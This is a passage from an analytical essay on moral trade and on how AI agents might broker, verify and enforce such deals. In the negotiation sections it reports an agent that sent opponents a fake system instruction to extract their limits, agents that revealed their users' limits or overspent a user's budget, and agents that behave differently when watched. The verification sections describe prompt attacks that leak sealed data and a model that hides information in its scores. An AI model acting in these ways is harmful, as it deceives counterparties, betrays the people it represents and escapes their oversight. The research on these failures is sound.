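Pelc makes a more hopeful claim about people who each care about a single cause and are indifferent to everyone else's. With no transaction costs, they could do as well through moral trade as if they all agreed on one cause. This is true of conduct, because one person can avoid meat, proprietary software and air travel all at once, so each of a thousand people could get the other 999 to follow their rule. But the claim is wrong about money. A thousand people with $100 each could give $100,000 to a cause they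 all shared, but if each had a separate cause, the average cause would get $100 however much they traded. Pelc acknowledges in a footnote that pooled effort may have scale effects, but the gap is a thousandfold even without them.

Pelc argues that polarization is making such single-minded people rarer by turning causes such as climate change and vaccination into party issues. This harms moral trade more than a widening gap between the parties does. In the donation model, a kept deal is worth 80 points however strongly donors feel about their parties. But if parks became a Democratic cause, a dollar to the parks might be worth nothing to a Republican, whose gain from the deal would disappear.

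Rising wealth may have the opposite effect. Pelc suggests that as Norwegians grow richer, they start to care about Brazil's forests and workers as well as their own, and can afford to act on that concern. Norway already supports the Amazon Fund, which compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving the rainforest standing. Pelc does not estimate which trend is stronger, and regards moral trade as second best to agreement.

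### Can a deal that both sides like make the world worse?

When a senator backs several government bills in return for one policy, the trade harms citizens who oppose both the bills and the policy. Ord thinks it very unlikely that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part, especially since many trades would also please outsiders.

Even if everyone takes part in moral trades, everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Suppose three factions can make deals in pairs, and each deal gives each partner 2 points but takes 5 from the third faction. If every pair makes a deal, each faction gains 4 points from its own two deals and loses 5 from the other one, for a net loss of 1. Ord therefore needs to assume that people usually lose less from other people's deals than they gain from their own. That is plausible when the money goes to Oxfam, but less so when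 legislators trade votes on laws that everyone must obey.

Easier bargaining could reduce these harms by letting outsiders offer something in return for changing a deal. Tomasik imagines factions that want to run computations involving suffering. People who care most about preventing suffering could give up some stars and planets in exchange for the others using slightly less efficient methods that cause none. Such bargaining protects only those who have something to offer or someone to offer it for them. As Forethought remarks about moral progress, chickens cannot speak up for themselves, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

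A deal that nobody objects to could still be bad if everybody is wrong about morality. Ord's reply that moral views probably cluster near the truth is convincing for most of the donation trades proposed so far, because they would move money from political campaigns to causes that most moral views favor, such as children's hospitals and poverty relief.

The reply is weaker for compromises about the far future. Forethought argues that people agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that they may agree much less once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly. If there is a correct moral view, Forethought expects most people to find it very weird. Ord adds that if our views pointed away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would make things worse too. The problem may therefore not be specific to moral trade, but that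 doesn't make trading on mistaken views any safer.

Moral trade could also reward bad behavior. In Ord's example, a man starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because somebody else will pay. He trusts buyers to withdraw offers that do more harm than good.

Suppose, though, that vegetarians pay 100 people to give up meat. Forty of them had started eating it only to get paid, and another 80 people started for the same reason but never received an offer. The buyers see 100 successes, but only 60 genuine meat eaters have stopped, and 80 new ones have started.

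Good statistics could reveal the problem without ending it. People start eating meat because they expect offers from the market as a whole, and one buyer's withdrawal barely changes that expectation. The person that buyer would have paid also keeps eating meat. Each buyer may therefore have good reason to continue even when all of them should stop. They would need to agree on a rule, such as paying only those who ate meat before the offers began, and find some way to check what people used to eat.

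## Can AI negotiators find moral trades and settle their terms?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute privately, without a regulator. In practice, finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often costs more than the deal is worth. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could greatly reduce these transaction costs. In the essay's scenario, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains with millions of other agents. A delivery truck's agent might find that it costs more to enter a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route. Krier thinks work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies.

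Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a similar case from economics in *The Coasean Singularity?*. Learning prices, negotiating, and writing and monitoring contracts take a lot of human labor, and software could do all of it at very low cost. Agents can also carry on many negotiations at once for months. They would therefore speed up the deals people already make and make some others worth attempting for the first time.

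Both works are mainly about commerce and local nuisances. A broker of moral trades would have to learn what its principal values, search for partners, propose packages and settle how much each side gives. Moral disagreement makes some of these tasks harder.

### Learning what the principal values

In Ord's proposed order book for opposing donations, each donor names an exchange rate. One donor, call them A, might pledge $6,000 to a gun rights group but agree to cancel each dollar against at least 0.8 dollars pledged to gun control. Few people could name such a rate off the top of their head. A broker could work it out from two easier questions: how much A's side achieves with a dollar compared with the other side, and how much A values a dollar to a neutral charity compared with a dollar to the cause. Call the answers *k* and *c*. For each dollar that A cancels at a rate of *r*, the cause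 loses a dollar, the disappearance of *r* opposing dollars is worth *r*/*k* to A, and the charity gets 1 + *r* dollars, each worth *c*. A breaks even when

*r* = (1 − *c*)/(*c* + 1/*k*).

If A thinks their side is twice as effective as the other side, and values a dollar to charity a third as much as a dollar to their own cause, the lowest rate A will accept is 0.8.

Fairly small mistakes can spoil the result. If the broker values a charity dollar at 25 cents instead of 33, the lowest acceptable rate rises to 1, and A misses every deal between the correct rate and 1. If the broker values it at 40 cents, the lowest rate falls to 0.67, and the agent will accept deals that A thinks make the world worse.

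Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may get its principal's preferences wrong because the principal can't state them fully or consistently, or because the agent misreads what the principal says. Getting them right is harder when more things matter to the principal. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features. A is like the seller, with two numbers to estimate. Paul is more like the buyer, because the value of a deal over his diet depends on how he feels about family dinners, how strict the rules are, how long they last and where Victoria's money goes.

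In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial marketplace, participants told the AI model Claude what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and their preferred negotiating style. Their answers became instructions for personal agents, which posted listings, haggled with each other and closed deals. The participants then met to swap the goods. Most people can name an asking price for something they own, but they have had no practice at putting a value on their convictions. A moral broker would probably do better to offer choices, such as $100 to Oxfam or $30 to the principal's own cause, and to revisit any answers that conflict.

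Agents might also infer values from behavior. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an assistant noticing that a home buyer keeps favoring houses with large windows near parks. This could go badly wrong in moral matters, because people often act against their convictions. An agent that read Paul's grocery receipts could not tell whether he thinks animals don't matter, or thinks eating them is wrong and does it anyway. In the first case, the agent should look for someone like Victoria. In the second, Paul may just want help giving up meat, and anyone who paid him to stop might be paying for something he was about to do anyway.

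### Searching for partners

A market with 10,000 members contains about 50 million possible pairs. A human broker could check only a sample of them, but software could check them all if it knew enough about each member. Neyman's team knew almost nothing about the campaign donors it emailed, but personal agents would know a great deal about their principals. Krier expects people to trust their agents with small matters first, such as the office thermostat and household chores, and with larger ones later. If they do, moral trade might not need its own platform, because agents could look for moral trades along with other kinds of deals. That would suit moral trade, which has so far been nobody's first priority.

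Some people would be embarrassed to reveal that they might trade away support for a cause. Shahidi and colleagues discuss a similar problem in hiring, where a job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the question suggests. If all agents routinely ask every permitted question, asking about leave reveals nothing about the job seeker. Agents could likewise ask each other about moral trades by default, so that a gun rights donor could make a deal without first advertising a willingness to compromise.

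Agents might also make better matching methods practical. In the *deferred acceptance* procedure, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, each vegetarian would propose a deal to their favorite meat eater. Each meat eater would provisionally keep the best proposal and reject the others, and the rejected vegetarians would propose to their next choice. When the proposals stop, no two people would prefer each other to their partners. People find it tedious to produce the long rankings this requires, but Shahidi and colleagues think agents could derive them from a written description of what someone wants. The procedure suits trades with standard terms because it matches people but doesn't set a price.

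Easy search can leave people with more offers than they can evaluate. When AI made it easy to write a tailored job application, employers received so many that it became harder to pick the right candidate. Similarly, if a thousand vegetarians' agents write to Paul, he will need an agent just to read the offers. A commenter on the essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, called this an arms race in which applicants use AI to mass-produce resumes and employers respond with AI interviewers. The commenter said it isn't obvious that the result is better overall.

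The same reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because they show how much people care. This is a stronger objection to making moral trade effortless than to making shopping effortless. Someone who spends an evening working out how to cancel their donation against an opponent's probably does support their side. But an agent can offer to cancel donations to 500 causes with no effort from its owner, who may never have meant to give to any of them. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to such floods of offers by charging for posts and other actions. A small fee per offer would discourage bluffers, but it would also bring back some of the transaction costs that agents were supposed to remove.

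### Proposing packages

Rebecca and Christopher made their deal because an onlooker thought of Oxfam. An AI broker could suggest deals to far more people, including combinations that few onlookers would think of, such as a side payment plus a promise to take turns. Good moral trades are mostly *integrative*, which is researchers' term for negotiations that involve several issues and in which each side can give way on those it cares less about. In a *distributive* negotiation, such as haggling over a used car, one side gains only what the other loses.

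*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested both kinds. The organizers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. The organizers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, what impression it left on its counterpart and how many turns it took. The later published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

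Another AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, so they earned more points in the integrative negotiations. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than cold agents did. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but created less value with the other side. One agent instructed to win by "ruthless tactics" did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. The overall winner analyzed its goals, priorities and limits before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

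These results are encouraging for moral trade, where a failed negotiation can leave two donors funding opposing sides and cancelling each other out. They are only correlations, since nobody assigned warmth at random and warm instructions may have been better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models. The bigger limitation for moral trade is that each exercise specified the goals and points, so no agent had to find out what a person valued.

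The best-known AI system for drafting joint positions is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Members of small groups in the UK each wrote their opinion on a public policy question, and a language model drafted several statements for each group. A second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner. The members criticized the winning draft, and the system used their comments to write new ones. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward.

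A broker could use the second model, because much of a broker's job is predicting how someone would rank a set of options. But the Habermas Machine searched for views that people already shared or could come to share, while moral trade uses their differences. Rebecca and Christopher might both sign a statement in favor of responsible gun ownership and still send $1,000 each to opposing lobbies. Their deal worked without any agreement about guns. People also give up nothing by signing a statement, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether they would accept an AI's proposal that required a sacrifice.

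More recent experiments let agents do the bargaining. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents negotiate over several rounds about how a hospital emergency center should divide scarce resources among patients with different needs and chances of survival. One agent follows an ethical framework such as utilitarianism, libertarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice. The other has no framework or has been biased by toxic prompts or slanted documents. This is about as close as research has come to AI bargaining over values, but it covers only a single joint decision, and neither agent speaks for a person who holds its view.

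### Fixing the price

Suppose a second donor, B, pledges $4,000 to gun control and wants each of their dollars to cancel at least $1.10 of A's, so B will give up at most about $0.91 for each of A's dollars. Since A wants at least $0.80, any rate from $0.80 to about $0.91 suits both. At $0.85, B's $4,000 cancels $4,706 of A's money, the neutral charity gets $8,706, and the remaining $1,294 goes to A's cause. With one-to-one matching, there would have been no deal, because B would have refused.

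The next table assumes that B, like A, thinks their own side is twice as effective. It shows each donor's gain as the extra dollars to their own cause that they would value equally.

| B's dollars per dollar of A's | Neutral charity gets | A's cause keeps | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $429 |
| 0.85 | $8,706 | $1,294 | $196 | $218 |
| 0.91 (exactly 1/1.1) | $8,400 | $1,600 | $400 | $0 |

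At 0.85, the deal is worth about $200 to each donor. An hour or two with a lawyer could easily cost that much, so a deal like this needs a very cheap broker.

Both donors also have a reason to lie. A would like a rate near 0.91 and B would like one near 0.80. If A's agent insists on 0.88 and B's agent demands 1.2 of A's dollars for each of B's (a rate of at most 0.83), they won't find a match, and $10,000 will go to two opposing lobbies. More conversation won't solve this, because it is what economists call *cheap talk*. The messages don't directly affect either side's payoff or commit anyone to anything, so each side can keep exaggerating.

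Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every mutually beneficial deal goes through under certain common conditions. The buyer and seller each know privately what the item is worth to them, neither can be sure a deal would benefit both, each may walk away, and no outsider adds money. For example, suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. About 44 percent of the beneficial deals then fail, but these are the deals with the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the total gain is lost.

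The proof applies even to donors who want nothing for themselves, because they still want more for their cause and can exaggerate to get it. An honest and highly capable AI broker faces the same limit as long as it has to rely on what the two sides report.

Krier is too optimistic that negotiating software can make honesty the best strategy. The essay imagines homeowners who must all agree before a developer can build. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier says owners then do best to answer honestly, because overstating only risks killing the deal. But the owners' figures determine the offer, so an owner who exaggerates may also raise the price, which will sometimes be worth the risk.

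This problem has partial remedies. A fixed one-to-one rate removes the reason to exaggerate, but it also rules out trades between pairs like A and B. An outsider could subsidize trades, but in the example with values from $0 to $100, making every good deal go through would cost as much on average as the deals are worth. The most promising remedy is a larger market. With hundreds of donors on each side, one person's offer hardly moves the rate, so exaggerating gains them little and may lose them their match. Brokers that are good at finding participants would therefore also make the bargaining more honest.

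### How faithfully do agents represent people?

An agent with sound instructions can still bargain badly if it reveals its principal's limit. The agent that claimed the most value in the competition by Vaccaro and colleagues exploited this weakness. According to MIT Sloan, it sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one. In the message, it promised not to see their answers. It also left one of the worst impressions of any agent in the competition.

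Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often agents make such mistakes when they act for someone else. The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. A simulated principal tells the agent which offers it may accept alone, which need permission and which it must always refuse. The agent succeeds only if it gets the right outcome (a deal within the limits, or no deal if none is possible) without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. A careful rule-based program succeeded 92 percent of the time. The 17 AI models Liu tested had success rates from 6 to 75 percent, and 48 percent of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the principal.

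Models revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. One agent seeking a credit on an internet bill asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would file a complaint if the offer stayed below $145, and it got $145. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the careful program's messages, the program's average share of the available gain dropped from 70 percent to zero. If A's agent revealed A's limit, B's agent could offer 0.80, and A would be no better off than without a deal.

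This was a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit every slip, which AI negotiators often fail to do. Liu also tested only models with downloadable weights, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The leading commercial models may do much better, though one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation in *Loyal Agents* (2026).

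Making agents more cautious can lead to fewer deals. Liu tested one model with protective instructions from another benchmark. The instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent, and fewer negotiations succeeded overall.

Agents can also ignore a user's limit instead of revealing it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. Watching the agent may not be a reliable check, since *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents negotiate differently when the user is present.

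All of these tests measure whether an agent follows a numerical instruction or keeps a list of secrets. In Liu's benchmark, the principal sometimes raised the limit partway through, and 13 percent of the agreements reached afterward met only the old limit. Moral views can also change during a negotiation, perhaps because of something the other side says, and that change may be much harder to detect than a new number.

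### When the thing traded is a moral commitment

A broker has to treat anything that its principal's moral view forbids as off limits, no matter what the other side offers. Ord's order book leaves no room for such limits, because it assumes that everyone will agree to a trade if offered enough. The three levels of permission in Liu's benchmark are a sensible model for a broker. Victoria could let her agent redirect small donations freely, require it to ask before promising anything about her conduct, and forbid any deal in which she eats meat.

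One of Krier's remedies for stubborn bargainers would work badly for moral trades. To discourage people from naming absurd prices, the essay suggests that they regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim. That may be reasonable for a plot of land, but for moral commitments it would tax people most heavily when they were least willing to give up their convictions.

Bargaining also depends on what rights each side starts with. Krier concedes that somebody must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, since this affects who ends up richer. Victoria has to offer Paul something because the law allows him to eat meat. To her, that may feel like rewarding him for giving up something wrong. An agent can't remove that feeling by making the deal easier to arrange, and it might bring her a hundred such offers a week.

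People may also care how their agent behaves. Krier cites research in which users wanted negotiating agents to respect their ethical boundaries and protect their reputation. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will not want an agent to overstate the minimum they would accept. The agent can withhold the true figure without lying, but it will sometimes get worse terms than an agent that bluffs.

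Another reader at the Cosmos Institute objected that much of a world with prices on everything is already possible and that people hate it. The reader doubted that handing the decisions to agents would help. Pelc's surveys suggest that most Americans don't mind a simple donation swap, but those respondents knew what they were agreeing to. A deal that an agent closes unnoticed, among thousands of others, might provoke more resentment when the principal finds out. Unnoticed deals also wouldn't work for promises about conduct, since Paul's agent can agree that he will stop eating meat, but Paul has to do it himself.

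No published experiment seems to have tested moral trades that AI agents arranged between real people, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit donors to opposing causes, as Pelc did, but give each donor $100 of real money to donate. An agent would interview some donors, find them partners and negotiate the rates, while others would get a plain one-to-one offer. A month later, the researchers could ask whether the donors still thought the deal reflected their values. They would also need a third group that never heard about trading, to show where the money would have gone otherwise.

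## Can AI check that each side keeps the deal and would not have acted that way anyway?

Victoria wants to know whether Paul has stopped eating meat, and whether he would have stopped without their deal. An AI verifier could often answer the first question, because there may be records of what Paul ate. It can give only a probability for the second, because there are no records of what he would have eaten without the deal.

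### Which promises leave a trace

| Promise | What an AI verifier could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Give $500 to Oxfam | The bank payment and the charity's receipt | A later refund |
| Give nothing to a lobby | Every account the donor connects | Cash, a second account, a gift through a relative |
| Vote for a bill in Congress | The public record | Very little |
| Vote for a candidate | At most, whether the person voted | The choice on the ballot |
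| Buy only cage-free eggs | Card and store records | Cash purchases, shopping by others in the household |
| Eat no meat | Groceries, deliveries and restaurant bills | Meals that other people buy or cook |
| Argue for a cause | Posts, articles and speeches | Private conversations, sincerity |

Proving that someone did not do something requires a complete set of records, while a single record can prove that they did. Rebecca can easily show Christopher her Oxfam receipt. To show that she hasn't also sent $1,000 to the gun rights lobby, she would have to open every account she owns, and he would have to believe that there were no others. Many moral trades depend on promises not to do something, because people often want their opponents to stop what they are doing.

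Legislators vote in public, and Ord points out that two people who trade votes only need to trust each other until both have voted. But citizens' ballots are secret, partly so that nobody can pay or bully them and then check how they voted. A verifier that could see how citizens voted would help vote buyers as much as vote swappers, so nobody should try to build one.

AI improves most on older software when it checks a promise to advocate for a cause. Older software could count someone's posts but not tell what they argued. A language model could read a year of posts and judge whether they supported the agreed cause. It would have more trouble catching someone who posted as promised but made weak arguments on purpose.

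### Inspecting private records without revealing them

Paul may want to prove that he has kept his promise without showing Victoria his bank statements. He could do this with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the program it is running. This signature, called a *remote attestation*, lets Victoria confirm from a distance that the program is the one she agreed to.

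Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built a prototype that fetches a person's financial, health or email records into such an environment, has a language model read them, and releases only a signed conclusion. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose a similar arrangement with strict limits on what the model may output. With the two designs combined, a check on Paul could work like this:

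1. Victoria and Paul agree on a model, the exact question, the accounts it may read and the answers it may give, in this case only YES or NO.
2. Both check the attestation, which would be different if anyone had altered the program.
3. Paul encrypts his login details so that only the sealed program can use them. The program fetches his records directly from his bank and grocery store, which gives him no chance to edit them.
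4. The model reads the records and answers the question. A separate filter blocks any output except YES or NO.
5. The environment signs the answer and erases the records. Victoria checks the signature and learns one word.

The bank doesn't have to cooperate, or even know about the deal, because the program logs in as Paul would. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a landlord wants to know about damage to a business property without watching the tenant all day. A model reviews the camera recordings each evening and alerts both sides only if the damage is severe.

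The same method could help before a deal. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who can't sell an idea without revealing it, and can't charge for it once the buyer has seen it. The proposed solution is for AI agents for the two sides to examine the invention and bargain inside a sealed environment. If both agents accept, the buyer gets the invention and the seller gets the money; otherwise the environment deletes everything. Paul's agent could likewise show Victoria's agent a year of grocery receipts to prove that he eats meat, without Victoria ever seeing them. The paper is economic theory about inventions, and nobody seems to have tried the idea on a moral trade.

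Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested how well a sealed model protects secrets against hostile prompts. Even on a sealed computer, three undefended models leaked protected details in 49 to 100 percent of their answers. They then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers, after which average leakage was 5 percent or less in every test. A clean answer to a question about a document took about 11 seconds. The attestations added less than 0.2 percent to the computing time, whereas purely cryptographic methods can take minutes to produce a single word.

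Accuracy was less impressive. On questions about a document, the protected models scored between 0.62 and 0.80 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers. These were small models, and the best current ones would surely do better. But many promises can be checked without a language model. One of the small models that Breckenridge and colleagues tested was always right about whether a shopper had bought a particular item, but found the highest price the shopper had paid only 83 percent of the time. Ordinary code inside the same environment would get both right. A sensible verifier would use code to add up Victoria's donations and save the language model for questions such as whether "chef's special, table 4" was likely to contain meat.

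The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting nearly £50 million into a programme to build this kind of infrastructure, with some of the money going to open-source tools and basic research. The programme plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), gives the examples of a patient who lets a researcher verify one fact in a health record without handing over the record, and a borrower who can be sure that a lender has deleted their financial history. The plan describes secure hardware as practical today but weaker than cryptography, and suggests using it when little money is at stake. Most moral trades between individuals would qualify. In early 2027, ARIA plans to open an arena where AI agents will run small businesses while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. This should be a harder test than any laboratory benchmark, but it will test trade in general rather than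 moral trade.

### Ways to cheat the verifier, and what it costs in privacy

Fetching records directly from the bank stops Paul from editing his statement, but he could still pay for a steak in cash, use a card he hasn't connected, or ask a roommate to do the shopping. A sealed program can certify only what the connected accounts contain. Cameras and other sensors might fill some of the gaps, but someone would then have to show that their readings are authentic, which ARIA lists among its open research problems.

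The hardware can fail too. Breckenridge and colleagues review attacks in which researchers extracted private data from sealed environments, forged attestations on one type of chip and, with physical access to a machine, stole the signing key. Someone with that key could sign any answer. Paul therefore shouldn't run the verifier on a computer at home. A large cloud company's data center is safer, but then both sides have to trust the company. In the πCreds prototype, Google signed the attestations, so users had to rely on Google as well as the chip. Even after engineers fix a flaw, the false certificates it produced stay in circulation unless verifiers start rejecting them.

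Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has a chance *p* of coming to light, and each colluder would then pay a penalty *F*, stealing the secret doesn't pay as long as its value is at most

*kF* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is one half, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth as much as the penalty. If three providers are needed to reconstruct the secret, it can be worth 21 times the penalty. The formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which is doubtful if all three providers use the same brand of chip. It still suggests that small deals are easier to protect than large platforms, because a thief would gain little from one person's grocery receipts but a great deal from records of a million people's diets, donations and politics.

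Even a one-word answer can reveal more than it seems to. If Victoria asks every day whether Paul has eaten meat, she will learn the exact date of any lapse, and perhaps guess that it was his brother's wedding. Asking once a quarter would reveal much less. A dishonest verifier could also choose a model that hides extra information in its answers. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model to signal a shopper's sex through the last digit of a score from 0 to 100. An observer could guess the sex correctly 55 to 65 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent when the model could give any score. A YES or NO leaves even less room for such signals, while a written explanation would leave much more.

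Paul still has to let a machine read about his private life, and anyone who shares his account is inspected too, without having agreed to it. Easy verification would also spread beyond moral trades. Breckenridge and colleagues propose applications in which employers base health benefits on a score for preventive care, and insurers adjust premiums according to how well customers manage a chronic illness. Once most people agree to such checks, those who refuse may look as if they have something to hide. ARIA acknowledges that making the world easier to verify could invite new surveillance, and plans to ban uses that could lead to it from its programme. For a $100 donation swap, an ordinary receipt and some trust are probably better than a perfect inspection.

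### How likely can "anyway" be before a deal stops being worth it?

Suppose that a year of Paul's vegetarianism is worth *V* to Victoria if he would otherwise have eaten meat, and that the deal costs her *C*. Let *q* be the chance that he would have stopped anyway. She should make the deal if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*.

If *V* is $1,000 and *C* is $400, *q* has to be below 0.6. When *q* is 0.5, she pays $400 for an expected benefit of $500, but when it is 0.7, the expected benefit is only $300. She can therefore accept quite a lot of doubt about Paul if the deal costs little compared with what she gets. This assumes that Paul keeps his promise.

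Better checks on compliance don't lower *q*, because people who would have stopped anyway pass every inspection. A strict verifier raises their share among those who get paid. Suppose that 40 out of 100 sellers would have stopped anyway, and that half of the other 60 try to stop but fail. If the verifier rejects those 30, the share of paid sellers who would have stopped anyway rises from 40 percent to 57 percent. Victoria still benefits from not paying the 30, but a perfect compliance record doesn't mean that the deal had a large effect.

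Low prices are a warning sign for the same reason. The least that someone will accept to give up meat depends on how much they would miss it, and a person who is about to give it up anyway misses nothing. Imagine 100 meat eaters, of whom 40 are about to stop. The minimum prices of the other 60 are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. A buyer who values each real change at $1,000 makes everyone the same offer:

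| Offer | Accept, but would have stopped anyway | Stop because of the offer | *q* | *q* must be below | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40 | 6 | 87% | 90% | $1,400 |
| $200 | 40 | 12 | 77% | 80% | $1,600 |
| $400 | 40 | 24 | 62.5% | 60% | −$1,600 |

The lowest offer attracts the highest share of people who would have avoided meat anyway, but it can still be worth making because so little money is at stake. A higher offer persuades more real meat eaters, but the buyer must also pay the higher price to all 40 people who needed no persuading. AI brokers could make this worse if buyers told them only to find the lowest price. If sellers named their prices honestly, such a broker would sign up those 40 first and report a good deal.

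Paul also has to ask what would have happened without Victoria's money. *Counterfactual Trust* points out that a charity may have limited room for more funding, in which case another donor might have paid for the same work. Her gift would still be money she would not otherwise have donated, but it would achieve little except to free up the other donor's money.

### What forest offsets show about baselines

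Sellers of forest carbon offsets have faced this problem on a large scale. A project earns credits for saving trees that would otherwise have disappeared, so its income depends on a *baseline*, a forecast of how much forest the area would have lost without the project. Developers have often prepared these forecasts themselves, within a certifier's rules, and the more loss they forecast, the more credits they can sell. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues compared 26 project sites in six countries with similar forests outside the projects. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had did so by much less than claimed.

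Compliance was easy to check because satellite images show whether trees are still standing. The credits were unreliable because of their baselines, the estimates of what would have happened without the credits. A moral trade that relies on Paul's own account of what he would have eaten has the same weakness, and Paul may also not know what he would have eaten.

Comparison groups would help here too, and a broker with many customers could create a good one. Suppose 200 people offer to give up meat for $400. The broker picks 100 at random, pays them, and asks the rest for permission to check on them a year later. If 45 of the unpaid group have stopped by then, *q* is about 0.45, give or take roughly 10 points. Even the top of that range is below 0.6, so the deals were worth making. This would not reveal which paid sellers would have stopped anyway, but a buyer of many pledges doesn't need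 to know that. The main risk is that people in the unpaid group keep eating meat in the hope of a later offer, which would make *q* look too low.

### Could an AI model predict what someone would have done?

A more ambitious approach is to build a *digital twin*, an AI model of a particular person, and ask it what that person would have done without the deal. Early results looked promising. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

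A broader test in 2025 had much less encouraging results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their digital twins in 19 new studies, and the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answers. The earlier twins may have done so well because social surveys mostly cover settled opinions. Whether Paul would have given up meat next year is more like the unfamiliar questions in the later test. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if Paul hasn't made that decision yet, even a very good model can't find it in his records.

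If a person takes the deal, nobody can check a digital twin's prediction of what they would have done that year without it. But a broker could turn some people away at random, compare its predictions for them with what they did, and learn how far to trust the predictions.

AI agents would be easier to predict than people. ARIA's plan mentions that agents could read each other's code and simulate each other's behavior. If a program decides where a foundation's money goes, a verifier could run a copy to see what it would fund without the proposed deal. But the foundation could have written the program with such a test in mind.

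Even mediocre predictions could be valuable if nobody tried to game them. Without a twin, the $400 offer in the table loses the buyer $1,600. Suppose the buyer uses a twin that classifies people correctly 70 percent of the time, and pays only those it predicts will keep eating meat. On average, the buyer would pay 12 of the 40 people who were about to stop anyway and about 17 of the 24 whom the offer persuades, and would gain about $5,300. But if all 40 learned to look like committed meat eaters, the buyer would pay all of them and the same 17, and would lose about $5,900, which is more than the loss without a twin.

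Fooling a prediction may be cheap. Breckenridge and colleagues had a small model score people's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10, based on 20 Amazon purchases worth $550 on average, then searched for extra purchases that would distort the score. Before tampering, the model's scores differed by 0.45 points on average from the nearest score given by three leading models. The gap grew to 1.24 points after $20 of well-chosen purchases and 1.75 after $100. The researchers used a fairly simple search and expect that a determined cheat could do better. Someone hoping to be paid $400 to give up meat could easily afford to buy a few steaks first, to make it look as if they would otherwise have kept eating it.

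Their suggested defenses include having several models score the same person independently and ignoring recent purchases. The second suits moral trade well, because a sealed verifier could check only receipts from before the offers began. This would help buyers avoid paying people who started eating meat for the money. It would work best when the market was new. Once people expected such offers to continue, some would start building a suitable history years in advance, and a rule that accepted only receipts from before the market existed would exclude everyone too young to have any.

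## Can AI make a moral trade binding?

A verifier can tell Victoria that Paul has gone back to eating meat, but it can't return the money she gave in return for his promise. A deal between strangers holds only if the expected penalty for cheating is larger than the gain. In the donation deal between a Democrat and a Republican, a player gains 60 points by cheating, so the expected penalty has to be more than 60 points. People can arrange such penalties without AI. AI could make these arrangements cheaper and add some new ones, but the strongest require both sides to give a machine real power over their money or their choices.

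### Repeated deals and reputation

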